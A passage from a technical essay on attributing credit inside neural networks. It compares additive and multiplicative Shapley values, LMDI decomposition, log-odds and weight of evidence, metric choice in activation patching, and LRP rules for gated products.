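where ψ₀ is the baseline prediction and there is one further contribution for each of the m features. This is completeness for products. Their second requirement is that the contributions preserve ratios. For a gate and a signal it reads

ψ_gate(with signal) / ψ_gate(without signal) = ψ_signal(with gate) / ψ_signal(without gate)

When present, the gate and the signal each multiply the other's contribution by the same factor. In the running example that factor is 1, because the ratio that measures each contribution does not depend on the other activation.

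The theorem says that if the model's outputs are always positive, exactly one set of contributions meets both requirements:

ψⱼ = exp(Shapley value of feature j for ln f)

The proof uses logarithms to turn products into sums and ratios into differences, then applies the result that the ordinary Shapley value is the only complete additive attribution that preserves differences in the corresponding sense. The same number can be computed without logarithms by taking the geometric mean of the ratios that a feature produces over all orders of adding the features. A feature that never changes the output gets ×1, and a feature that lowers the output gets a number below 1.

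The proof only changes the scale, so it can't justify the choice of scale. An analyst who prefers differences gets the ordinary Shapley value from an equally good theorem. Taking logarithms also doesn't always remove interactions, and the formula evenly splits any that remain, as the additive version does.

Bouneder and colleagues take the uniqueness result from game theory, where two papers by Ortmann are easy to confuse. Ortmann (2013), *A cooperative value in a multiplicative model*, is the source of the X-SHAP formula and measures what a group of players achieves as a multiple of a standard base. If the gate alone multiplies a base of 2 by 3, the signal alone multiplies it by 4 and both together multiply it by 12, their values are 3 and 4. Ortmann (2000), *The proportional value for positive cooperative games*, also requires preserved ratios, but its values must sum to the total. Two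 players therefore divide the total in proportion to what each achieves alone. In the same example, raising the gate alone gains 4, raising the signal alone gains 6 and raising both gains 22, so the gate gets 8.8 and the signal 13.2, each 2.2 times its solo gain. The proportional value therefore belongs to the additive account, although its name and axiom make it look multiplicative. Feldman treats proportional division as a second mode of sharing alongside the linear one, and *A multiplicative potential approach to solutions for cooperative TU-games* introduces another counterpart of the Shapley value, so the term "multiplicative Shapley value" is ambiguous without a formula.

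The 2013 paper applies its value to insurance pricing, and X-SHAP has the same users in mind. Actuaries often use a generalised linear model with a logarithmic link, which predicts the exponential of a weighted sum. Each variable then multiplies the prediction by a factor of its own. Bouneder and colleagues show that, for independent features, X-SHAP recovers exactly these factors, measured from the average:

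ψⱼ = exp(βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ))

where βⱼ is the variable's coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1 per year, a car five years older than average multiplies the prediction by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

To represent a missing feature, X-SHAP fills in values from a reference sample and takes the geometric mean of the predictions, where SHAP takes the ordinary mean. The choice of mean matters when outputs are multiplied. *mSHAP* (2021) builds additive scores for a model whose output is the product of two other models' outputs, using the scores for each of the two. Multiplying the two sums leaves a discrepancy, since the mean of a product is usually not the product of the means. If the reference sample is just the two states of the running example, the gate averages 2 and the signal 5, which multiply to 10, but the output averages 13. The method spreads this discrepancy of −3 over all the scores. Geometric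 means leave no discrepancy, because those of the gate and the signal, √3 and 4, multiply to 4√3, which is the geometric mean of the output. Dehez points out that this holds whether or not the factors are independent. The drawback is that the contributions then explain a departure from the geometric mean, which is lower than the average cost that an insurer has to cover.

Bouneder and colleagues tested X-SHAP on three datasets: house prices in Boston (506 rows, 13 features), diabetes progression (442 rows, 10 features) and car insurance claims (8,161 rows, 23 features). On each, they trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which both combine many decision trees. The contributions multiplied to the predictions up to rounding error, as the method is designed to ensure. The estimates stabilized once the algorithm used more than 500 combinations of present and missing features.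 That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations for the insurance data, but about half of the 1,024 possible for the diabetes data.

On the diabetes data with a random forest, X-SHAP and ordinary SHAP ranked the features almost identically, with two pairs in a different order. Bouneder and colleagues read this as a sign that X-SHAP is consistent with established tools. But the similar rankings also give little reason to prefer either method, because nobody knew the true contributions in any of these datasets. None of the tests involved neural networks, which the paper's plans mention only as a kind of model for which someone might write a faster version of X-SHAP.

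### From logarithms back to a sum

To convert the gate's ×3 into a share of the 22 units, one can borrow a method from energy economists. They write a country's emissions as a product of factors such as the size of the economy and the emissions per unit of output, and they want to report the change due to each factor in tonnes. Their most popular tool is the logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI, for which Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*, provides a guide. It relies on the logarithmic mean of two positive numbers:

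L(a, b) = (a − b) / (ln a − ln b), with L(a, a) = a

Rearranging gives a − b = L(a, b) × ln(a/b), so multiplying a logarithmic contribution by L converts it into units of the output. For the running example,

L(24, 2) = 22 / ln 12 ≈ 8.85

and the gate gets 8.85 × ln 3 ≈ 9.73 while the signal gets 8.85 × ln 4 ≈ 12.27. These sum to 22.

The formula is much older than its use in energy studies. de Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, traces it to Montgomery's work on price indices from 1929, which Ang, Zhang and Choi arrived at again in 1998. It also has a close relation to Integrated Gradients. Suppose that the gate and the signal each grow at a constant percentage rate instead of moving in a straight line, so that at time t the gate is 3ᵗ, the signal is 2·4ᵗ and the output is 2·12ᵗ. The gate earns credit at the rate

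signal × growth of gate = 2·4ᵗ × 3ᵗ ln 3 = 2·12ᵗ ln 3

Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives ln 3 × 22/ln 12, or 9.73 again. The logarithmic mean is thus another way to make contributions add up, using a different path from baseline to actual values.

The logarithmic split does not contradict the theorem that singles out 10 and 12, because it fails one of the theorem's conditions, Affine Scale Invariance. Measuring the gate in other units does not affect the split, but moving the gate's zero point would change its percentage growth. That would be a serious objection for temperatures in Celsius, whose zero is a convention. It seems less serious for a factor in a product, because a factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

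The Shapley value and the logarithmic mean usually give almost the same result. Dehez gives an example with three factors of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, whose product exceeds 1 by 1.52. The Shapley value divides this excess into 0.303, 0.553 and 0.663, and the logarithmic mean divides it into 0.300, 0.553 and 0.667. De Boer compared such methods on carbon dioxide emissions in the Netherlands, split into five factors, and found the results very close. His comparison is relevant here because the Bennet method from index theory, generalised to many factors, is the same as the Shapley value.

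Shapley values and the logarithmic mean diverge when one factor changes far more than the other. If the gate rises from 1 to 100 and the signal only from 2 to 4, the Shapley values are 297 for the gate and 101 for the signal, while the logarithmic mean gives 346 and 52. Neither matches the ablation effects, which are 396 and 200. Converting ratios back to a sum requires dividing the interaction again, which loses the agreement with ablations that made ratios attractive.

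Economists have argued over whether adding up exactly should count in LMDI's favour. Muller (2006), in *Putting decomposition of energy use and pollution on a firm footing*, thinks it shouldn't, because any such decomposition approximates an integral over a period for which the analyst knows only some values, often one a year. An approximation normally leaves an error, so a method with no remainder has probably assigned the error to the factors. In a later summary, Muller adds that LMDI lacks theoretical support, but that it did better than a simpler index over long intervals in simulations with known integrals. Growth at constant percentage rates is one case where LMDI is exact for a single product. The economic evidence doesn't show whether that is a natural path for a network's activations.

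Many quantities are sums of products, such as the combined output of a layer of gated neurons. If every product has the same kinds of factors, LMDI can handle these sums by applying the logarithmic mean to each product and adding the results. Suppose a second neuron's gate also triples while its signal stays the same, so its activation rises from 10 to 30. LMDI attributes all 20 units to its gate. For the two neurons together, the gates contribute 9.73 + 20 = 29.73 and the signals contribute 12.27, which add up to the total rise of 42, from 12 to 54.

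When these totals are converted back into ratios, the version of LMDI that stays consistent between single products and their total assigns the gates a factor of about 2.90, although every gate tripled. De Boer describes this as a failure of proportionality. Averaging over orders, as X-SHAP does, gives exactly 3 here, but de Boer notes that this average, which he calls the Fisher index, is not consistent when groups are combined into larger groups. He recommends choosing a method according to whether one needs proportionality or consistency.

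Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain changes in business data in *Explaining the "Why"*. They avoid LMDI for a different reason, objecting that it is tailored to particular kinds of measures. A count of distinct items, for example, is neither a sum nor a product of the counts in its subgroups. They use Shapley values instead, and consider the hard part of the problem to be dividing the interaction in a way that isn't arbitrary.

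### Zeros and changes of sign

The numbers so far have all been positive, but network activations are often zero or negative. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined, and taking logarithms of a product doesn't help because the logarithm of zero is undefined too. The additive account still gives an answer, though not always an informative one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a case in which each of d features gets 1/d of the output whatever its value, and concludes that Shapley values are conceptually limited for models that are not additive.

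Users of LMDI commonly replace each zero with a tiny number, such as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wood and Lenzen argue in *Zero-value problems of the logarithmic mean Divisia index decomposition method* that this can produce significant errors. Ang and Liu (2007) discuss that criticism and cite several studies in which the replacement gives converging results.

In the running example, suppose the gate rises from 0 to 3 and the signal from 2 to 8, so the output rises from 0 to 24. Replacing the gate's zero with 10⁻¹⁰ gives the gate 22.7 of the 24 units and the signal 1.3. With 10⁻²⁰ the signal gets only 0.7, and as the replacement approaches zero, the signal's share does too, however much the signal grew. Integrated Gradients gives the signal 9. If both activations start at zero, the answer depends on the two replacements, and nothing in the network determines which values are right. Using 10⁻¹⁰ for both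 gives the gate about half of the 24 units, but using 10⁻¹⁰ for the gate and 10⁻²⁰ for the signal gives the gate only a third.

A nonzero baseline, such as an average or the activation on another input, avoids division by zero but not changes of sign. In a SwiGLU neuron, both the signal and the gate can have either sign, though the gate never falls below about −0.28. If the gate goes from −0.2 to 3 while the signal goes from 2 to 8, the output goes from −0.4 to 24.

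The ratios still multiply correctly (−15 × 4 = −60) and still predict the ablations. But the gate's ratio, −15, has no real logarithm, so the gate has no logarithmic contribution for LMDI to convert. That ratio is also very sensitive to how close the baseline is to zero. Changing the baseline gate to −0.02 changes the ratio from −15 to −150, but the rise in the output only changes from 24.4 to 24.04, and the gate's Shapley value from 16 to 15.1.

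Index theorists have also argued about negative values. *A residual-free decomposition of the sources of carbon dioxide emissions* (Chung and Rhee, 2001) proposed another index because LMDI could not handle them. *Negative-value problems of the logarithmic mean Divisia index decomposition approach* (Ang and Liu, 2007) then presented an analytical solution and claimed that LMDI now applied to any decomposition. De Boer points out that users must apply this procedure separately to each change of sign, and finds it so cumbersome that he recommends other methods. Two negative values cause no problem, because their ratio is positive. In De Boer's data, only one category, changes in stocks, switched sign. He distributed it over the other categories before using logarithms, which is reasonable for stocks but has no obvious equivalent for a neuron.

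Keeping the signs separate doesn't solve the problem either. Mohammadi and colleagues compute long products by adding the logarithms of the absolute values and multiplying the signs, and they switch to a method without logarithms or division if a factor is zero. That works for computing Shapley values because they need only the product itself. But using the logarithms of absolute values for attribution would treat a fall from 2 to −24 exactly like a rise from 2 to 24, even though these are opposite changes for a layer that adds the neuron's output to something else.

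### A product inside a sum

Once something else is added to the product, the gate's effect on the output depends on the order of the changes, even when it is measured as a ratio and all the numbers are positive. If the output is 100 + gs, it is 102 at the baseline and 124 at the actual values. Raising the gate first takes the output from 102 to 106, a factor of 1.039. Raising the gate last takes it from 108 to 124, a factor of 1.148. The gate still triples the product in both cases.

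X-SHAP takes the geometric mean of the two orders. The gate gets √(1.039 × 1.148) ≈ 1.092 and the signal gets 1.113, which multiply to 124/102 ≈ 1.216. These scores meet both requirements of the theorem, but they don't match the ablations. Ablating the gate divides the output by 1.148, and ablating the signal divides it by 1.170. Scores and ablations therefore disagree again, although the multiplicative account had seemed to make them agree.

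| Added constant | Gate's factor if changed first | Gate's factor if changed last | Gate's share of the change in the logarithm (X-SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 44.2% |
| 10 | 1.333 | 1.889 | 44.3% |
| 100 | 1.039 | 1.148 | 45.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 1.016 | 45.4% |

The last column approaches 45.5%, the gate's share under the additive Shapley value (10 of 22), because a logarithm is almost a straight line over a small relative change. If the constant is large, taking logarithms does little more than rescale the output, and the interaction is nearly as large a part of the change as before. The gate's gain in units is 4 if it changes first and 16 if it changes last, whatever the constant.

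Every gated neuron is in this position because its output is added to the residual stream. Suppose the neuron's weight onto some direction in the stream is 0.5, and everything else in the stream contributes 50 in that direction. The total rises from 51 to 62, so all the ratios are the same as for 100 + gs. If other heads and neurons had contributed 5 instead of 50, the gate's factors would be those in the row for 10. The gate's apparent effect on the stream therefore depends on components unrelated to the gate. If they had contributed −10, the total would go from −9 to 2 and the logarithm would not exist. Dehez mentions the underlying difficulty in passing, which is that the sum of two product games is not a product game.

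A similar problem arises on the other side of the neuron, because the signal is itself a sum over earlier features. Suppose the signal rose from 2 to 8 because feature A added 4 and feature B added 2. As a ratio, A contributes ×3 if it comes first (2 to 6) and ×2 if it comes last (4 to 8). As a difference, it contributes 4 in either order. The total ratio of ×4 clearly describes the change in the signal, but dividing it between A and B brings back the dependence on order that ratios were supposed to remove.

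One can switch between multiplicative and additive accounts where the computation switches between multiplying and adding. The logarithmic mean assigns the signal 12.27 of the neuron's 22 units, which can be divided between A and B in proportion to what they added, giving A 8.18 and B 4.09. Multiplying by the weight of 0.5 converts these shares to units of the residual stream, where the neuron's term rose by 11: 4.86 for the gate, 4.09 for A and 2.05 for B. The shares add up to the exact total, provided the gate and the signal don't cross zero. But the scores now depend on the choice of path instead of the order, and they still don't predict what an ablation would do.

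For that purpose it is better to keep the ratio but apply it to the neuron's own term, not the whole stream. On the input to be explained, the term is 12, and the gate contributes ×3 to it. Ablating the gate reduces the term to 4, so the stream directly after the neuron falls by 8, whatever the other components have added.

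## Log-odds, where a sum of scores is a product of odds

At the output of a language model, the additive and the multiplicative account are the same account. The softmax there exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so token a has probability

p_a = exp(z_a) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where z_a is the token's logit and the sum runs over all tokens. In the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels:

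p_a / p_b = exp(z_a − z_b)

This ratio is the odds of a against b. Its logarithm, the log-odds, is the logit difference, and *Distilled Circuits* (2025) writes it in this form. If contributions c₁, …, cₙ add up to a change in the logit difference, the product of exp(c₁), …, exp(cₙ) is the factor by which the odds change. Murdoch and Szlam used this to split the output of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, into one factor per word.

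Suppose a model starts at even odds between two tokens, one component adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1. The first multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.39 and the second by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so the odds end at 7.39 × 0.37 ≈ 2.72. The order makes no difference. It does on other scales, even if these are the only two tokens:

| Scale | +2 applied first | +2 applied second | −1 applied first | −1 applied second |
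|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 1.00 | −0.62 | −0.19 |
| Probability | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

On the log-odds scale, there is no interaction term to divide between the two components, so the scores satisfy completeness and also predict the effect of removing either component's term.

### Why a difference and not a single logit

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor e⁵ cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits, but not the logits themselves. The amount added can vary with the input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily without changing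 the loss.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering an image classifier so that it adds the same amount to every class's logit. That amount depends strongly on the units at one corner of the last pooling layer. The classifier's probabilities stay the same, as do the heatmaps computed from them, but heatmaps computed from a single logit become strongly distorted. The difference between two logits would not change, because the added amount cancels.

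A common remedy is to subtract the average of all the logits from each one. The result is well defined because it is again a difference:

z_a − mean(z) = ln p_a − mean(ln p)

It compares token a with the geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities. That may not be the comparison one wants, because a component that makes every name more likely gets a positive score for "Mary" even if it doesn't favour "Mary" over "John".

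### The final normalisation

The model normalises the residual stream before it computes the logits. With r for the whole stream, rₖ for the term that component k adds to it, γ for the gain and w_a for the weights that produce the logit of token a,

z_a − z_b = Σₖ (w_a − w_b) · (γ ⊗ rₖ) / RMS(r)

Every term is divided by RMS(r), which depends on all the terms. We can therefore read the formula as a sum of separate contributions only if we treat RMS(r) as a constant.

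Suppose three components write (4, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2) to a stream with two entries, and only the first entry affects the logit difference, with a weight and gain of 1. The stream is then (2, 2) and its root mean square is 2, so the contributions are 2, −1 and 0, as in the example above. Removing the second component raises the logit difference from 1 to 1.26, rather than to the 2 predicted by its contribution, because the stream becomes (4, 2) and its root mean square rises to 3.16. The odds rise to 3.5 instead of 7.4. Removing the third component, whose calculated contribution is 0, raises the logit difference from 1 to 1.41.

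The error should be small when a component is a small part of the stream, as most are in a large model. Since the divisor is positive and shared, freezing it can't change the sign of a contribution or the ranking of contributions on a given input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the logit difference as linear in the residual stream, which is true only when the divisor is frozen. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) more carefully call it "mostly" linear.

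### Weight of evidence

Multiplying odds by factors is much older than the softmax. In 1941 Alan Turing, who was breaking codes at Bletchley Park, needed a name for the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. He called it the factor in favour of the hypothesis. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey from 1985, calls its logarithm the weight of evidence:

W(H : E) = log [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

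Adding this weight to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six a third of the time. Each six multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by (1/3)/(1/6) = 2, and each other result multiplies them by (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8. Two sixes and three other results multiply the odds by 2² × 0.8³ ≈ 2.05.

Good also gives a reason to prefer this scale. He assumes that the weight depends only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, and that the final probability depends only on the weight and the initial probability. The weight must then be an increasing function of the ratio above, and if weights are also required to add, it must be the logarithm of that ratio, in any chosen base. He rejects measuring weight by the difference in probability because that treats a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 like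 a rise from 3/4 to 1. The first triples the odds, while the second would take infinitely strong evidence, and the same increase from 0.9 would give an impossible probability of 1.15.

The scale also matters for averages. If the die is in fact fair, the average factor in favour of its being loaded is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1, which looks like no evidence. Turing showed that this average is 1 for any wrong hypothesis. The average weight is −0.07 in natural logarithms, which correctly favours the fair die, and Good considers it more meaningful than the average factor. There is a similar reason to average a component's contributions to the logit difference over many prompts, rather than its factors. A component that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the others has an average contribution of 0 but an average factor of 3.76.

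The weights of the throws simply add because the throws are independent once one knows which die it is. Otherwise the second piece of evidence has to be weighed in the light of the first:

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ given E₁)

If E₁ and E₂ are independent given H and also given not-H, the last term is W(H : E₂). This assumption, known as conditional independence, often fails, as when a second witness only repeats what the first one told him and so adds no evidence.

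To explain a classifier's prediction, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) compared it with the prediction made without knowledge of one feature. Weight of evidence was one of three measures they proposed for the difference. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) weigh the features in sequence, each given those before it. The weights add up to the total weight of evidence, but they can depend on the sequence. Where the conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues assume conditional independence, as the naive Bayes classifier does. They used a naive Bayes classifier to test how accurately the weights can be estimated. The assumption is true by construction for that classifier, so, as they acknowledge, the test doesn't measure the error that the assumption causes elsewhere.

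Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, weigh each feature given all the others. If the rest of an applicant's record implies a 10% risk of default and credit card use raises it to 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so credit card use has a weight of ln 2.25, or about 0.81. These weights need not add up to the weight of all the features together. If two entries in the record report the same missed payment, each has zero weight given the other, even though the pair is informative. If the risk depends only on whether two yes-or-no features differ, each has the full weight given the other, so the sum is twice the total. Ablation effects can fail to add up in the same way. Sudjianto and Burakov restore the total by averaging each feature's weight over all the orders in which the features can be added, which gives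 each feature half the total in both examples.

Log-odds remove interactions between the terms that the network adds just before the softmax, but not between inputs. The sum of those terms is exact whether or not the evidence is independent. Suppose two attention heads respond to the same clue and each adds 2 to the logit difference. Together they multiply the odds by e⁴, even if the clue only justifies a factor of e². The contributions correctly describe what the network computed, but they are not weights of evidence in Good's sense.

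### Shapley values on two scales

Shapley values depend on the output scale too. For the two components that add 2 and −1, the Shapley values are 2 and −1 on the log-odds scale, and 0.42 and −0.19 on the probability scale. If the odds start at about 20 to 1 (a log-odds of 3) instead of even, the log-odds values stay the same, but the probability values shrink to 0.07 and −0.04, and the ratio of their sizes falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

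*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives how Shapley values generally depend on the output scale in models that apply a curve to a weighted sum of features. On the scale of the weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value depends only on its own value and its mean. On the probability scale it also depends on the other features and on their variance. On the scale of a yes-or-no decision, Shapley values can differ considerably between two nearly identical cases on either side of the cutoff.

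For naive Bayes, weights of evidence and Shapley values are almost the same. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) shows that a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds is its weight of evidence minus the average of that weight over the data (times a constant, if the classifier weights its features). *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) adds that, with two classes, a feature's two scores therefore differ by the same amount for every person, so the distance between two people's explanations is the same under both.

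In other models, a "missing" feature has to be averaged out, so there is a further choice between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give a case where the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the missing feature. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds, the kind of mean that X-SHAP uses. Averaging the probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, and then converting to log-odds gives 1.05, which is what an observer who doesn't know the feature should believe. Two tools that both report "SHAP values in log-odds" can therefore disagree about the same prediction.

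Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that log-odds are a natural unit of confidence. They also gave their explanations to ten machine learning practitioners, who rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7 on average. Most could use the explanations, but seven struggled with the initial probabilities of the classes, and some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value.

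### The choice of scale in activation patching

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. In one experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured in the probability of the right answer, and 1.22 times as large when measured in the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of swapping the subject, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77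 for logit difference, so which tokens mattered more depended on the measure.

Nobody knows the right ratio for that experiment. A second experiment is a better check, because earlier work had already identified many of the heads involved. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary", and two of its heads are known to work against this answer. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, but missed one when they measured the probability of "Mary". That probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and their threshold for detecting a head was a fall of about 0.027. After a stronger corruption the probability was 0.0005, and they missed both heads. They missed them because multiplying the odds by a given factor lowers a small probability by fewer percentage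 points. A head that multiplies the odds by 0.37 lowers a probability of 0.5 by 23 percentage points, but a probability of 0.03 by less than 2.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. The case against probability is solid where a corruption pushes it close to zero, but not everywhere. With random noise, the probability of "Mary" stayed at 0.13 and both heads were still detected. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters.

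Heimersheim and Nanda also argue from the architecture that a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, because its output is added to a sum. It can't easily multiply the logit difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 0.20, because it would have to adjust its output to those of the other components. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Log-probability avoids this problem near zero, but it barely changes once the right answer is the model's top guess. It also can't distinguish a component that raises the logit of "Mary" from one that raises the logits of names in general.

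The logit difference can also be misleading. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any patch that damages the model and makes its output more uniform will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra effort.

Later papers differ on which measure to use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats the recommendation of the logit difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probabilities for singular and plural verbs. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the logit difference for the "Mary" task. It uses summed probabilities for a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any number above 41 is right.

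The exception is justified because, with many right answers, the log-odds of a right answer against a wrong one are the logarithm of one sum of exponentials minus the logarithm of another, which is not linear in the stream. Summing the logits of the right answers and subtracting those of the wrong ones would keep the linearity, but there are 58 right numbers and 42 wrong ones, so adding 1 to every logit would change the result by 16 without changing any probability. Averaging the logits within each group fixes this, but it gives a number with almost no probability as much weight as the most likely one.

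KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the original, so it covers all tokens at once and penalises changes in either direction. But it also adds its own curvature. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a step-shaped curve even when the activations changed linearly just before the logits.

Even with the logit difference, a percentage threshold can correspond to different changes in odds in different models. *Distilled Circuits* keeps a component if ablating it lowers the logit difference by at least 20% of its original value. That value is 6.12 in the paper's large model and 3.75 in its small one, so ablating a component must divide the odds by at least 3.4 in the large model, but only 2.1 in the small one, to meet the threshold.

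### Inside the network

None of this applies to a hidden feature, because no softmax follows it. The next layer multiplies the activation itself by weights and adds the results. One can exponentiate any activation and call the result odds, but the next layer doesn't use that number.

A sigmoid gate multiplies a signal by σ, a number between 0 and 1 whose log-odds are the gate's input. Raising that input from 0 to 2 multiplies the odds, σ/(1 − σ), by 7.39, but raises σ only from 0.50 to 0.88, a factor of 1.76. Attention applies a softmax over positions, so adding 2 to one position's score multiplies the ratio of its weight to any other position's weight by 7.39. But the position's contribution to the block's output depends on the weight itself, not on that ratio.

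The equivalence doesn't help divide credit between factors multiplied earlier in the network either. Suppose the neuron with gate 3 and signal 8 feeds into the logit difference with a weight of 0.1, and its activation rises from 2 to 24 as before. This increase adds 2.2 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds by 9.03. If the gate rises before the signal, the gate's rise adds 0.4 and multiplies the odds by 1.49. If the gate rises after the signal, its rise adds 1.6 and multiplies the odds by 4.95. Tripling the gate always triples the neuron's term in the logit difference, which cubes the term's factor in the odds, but the size of that change depends on the signal.

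## How credit is passed through gates, attention and normalisation

Tracing a logit back to earlier features requires a choice about how to split the credit for each product among its factors. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that make this choice with a fixed rule for each type of layer. They take the output's value as the total credit, called relevance in LRP papers, and pass it back one layer at a time. Each neuron passes on exactly as much credit as it receives. This property is called conservation, and it is the layer-by-layer form of completeness. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares the flow of credit to that of electric charge for this reason.

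In a linear layer, each earlier activation gets credit in proportion to its term in the sum:

Rⱼ = R × aⱼwⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

where R is the later neuron's credit and Rⱼ is the part that goes to activation j. If the terms are 2, −3 and 2 and the neuron has a credit of 10, the three activations get 20, −30 and 20. These numbers are large because the terms nearly cancel. LRP users often add a small constant to the denominator, which shrinks the numbers but loses some of the credit.

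### The rules for 3 × 8

A product has no separate terms for its inputs, so there are several rules for assigning credit to them. For example, if the gate is 3, the signal is 8 and both baselines are zero, the choice of rule determines how we pass the neuron's whole output of 24 back to the gate and the signal.

Gradient times input is the activation-times-derivative formula from the first section. The derivative with respect to the gate is 8 and the derivative with respect to the signal is 3, so each factor gets 24 and the total is 48. The signal-take-all rule gives the gate 0 and the signal 24. The half rule gives each of them 12. The proportional rule splits the output in proportion to the sizes of the two factors, so the gate gets 3/11 of it, or 6.55, and the signal gets 8/11, or 17.45.

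The factors then pass their credit on to earlier features. Suppose the layer is bilinear and two features feed the neuron. Feature A adds 2 to the gate and 6 to the signal, while feature B adds 1 to the gate and 2 to the signal. Without A, the gate would be 1 and the signal 2, which are their usual baseline values in this example. A then gets two thirds of the gate's credit and three quarters of the signal's.

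| Rule | Gate | Signal | Sum | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 48 | 34 | 14 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Half rule | 12 | 12 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Proportional rule | 6.55 | 17.45 | 24 | 17.45 | 6.55 |
| Fall in output when ablated alone | 24 | 24 | 48 | 22 | 12 |

Gradient times input matches the effects of ablating the gate and the signal but overstates those of ablating A and B. The other rules understate the effects of ablating A and B. They nearly agree with each other here only because A and B each feed both factors. If A fed only the gate and B only the signal, A would get no credit under signal-take-all and 12 under the half rule.

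The proportional rule is the hardest to defend because its credits can exceed the output in magnitude when the gate and signal have opposite signs. With a gate of 3 and a signal of −8, the output is −24 and the factors sum to −5. The gate's credit is 3/(−5) of −24, or 14.4, and the signal's is −38.4. These still sum to −24, but the signal's credit is larger in magnitude than the output. With a signal of −3.01, the output is only −9.03, but the credits are about 2,709 and −2,718. Using absolute values in the shares fixes this problem, and gives credits of −6.55 and −17.45 for a signal of −8.

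Both versions also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying a bilinear neuron's gate weights by 10 and dividing its signal weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but it changes the factors from 3 and 8 to 30 and 0.8 and raises the gate's credit from 6.55 to 23.4.

In an LSTM, Arras and colleagues apply the proportional rule to the values before the activation functions, which makes its credit assignments even stranger. A half-open sigmoid gate has an input of 0 and gets no credit, while a nearly closed gate has a large negative input and can get most of the credit. They also needed a stabilising constant of 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

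### Why gradient times input doubles the credit

The total of 48 follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by t multiplies its output by tᵏ:

f(tx) = tᵏ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x)

The left side is the sum of all the gradient-times-input credits, so these credits always add up to k times the output.

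A ReLU and a linear layer without a bias both have degree 1, so gradient times input conserves credit through them. The product gs has degree 2, because doubling both factors quadruples it, so the credit doubles. RMSNorm has degree 0, because doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. Its credits therefore sum to zero, so a network that gains credit at its gates can lose all of it at its normalisation layers. For the vector (3, 4), the first entry of the output is 0.85, and the two inputs get credits of 0.54 and −0.54 for it.

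Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, derive the doubling directly for Mamba, a type of sequence model that carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. Each Mamba block multiplies the output of this state by a gate, y = z_A × z_B, where both factors depend on the same input x. If both factors are linear in x, the product rule gives

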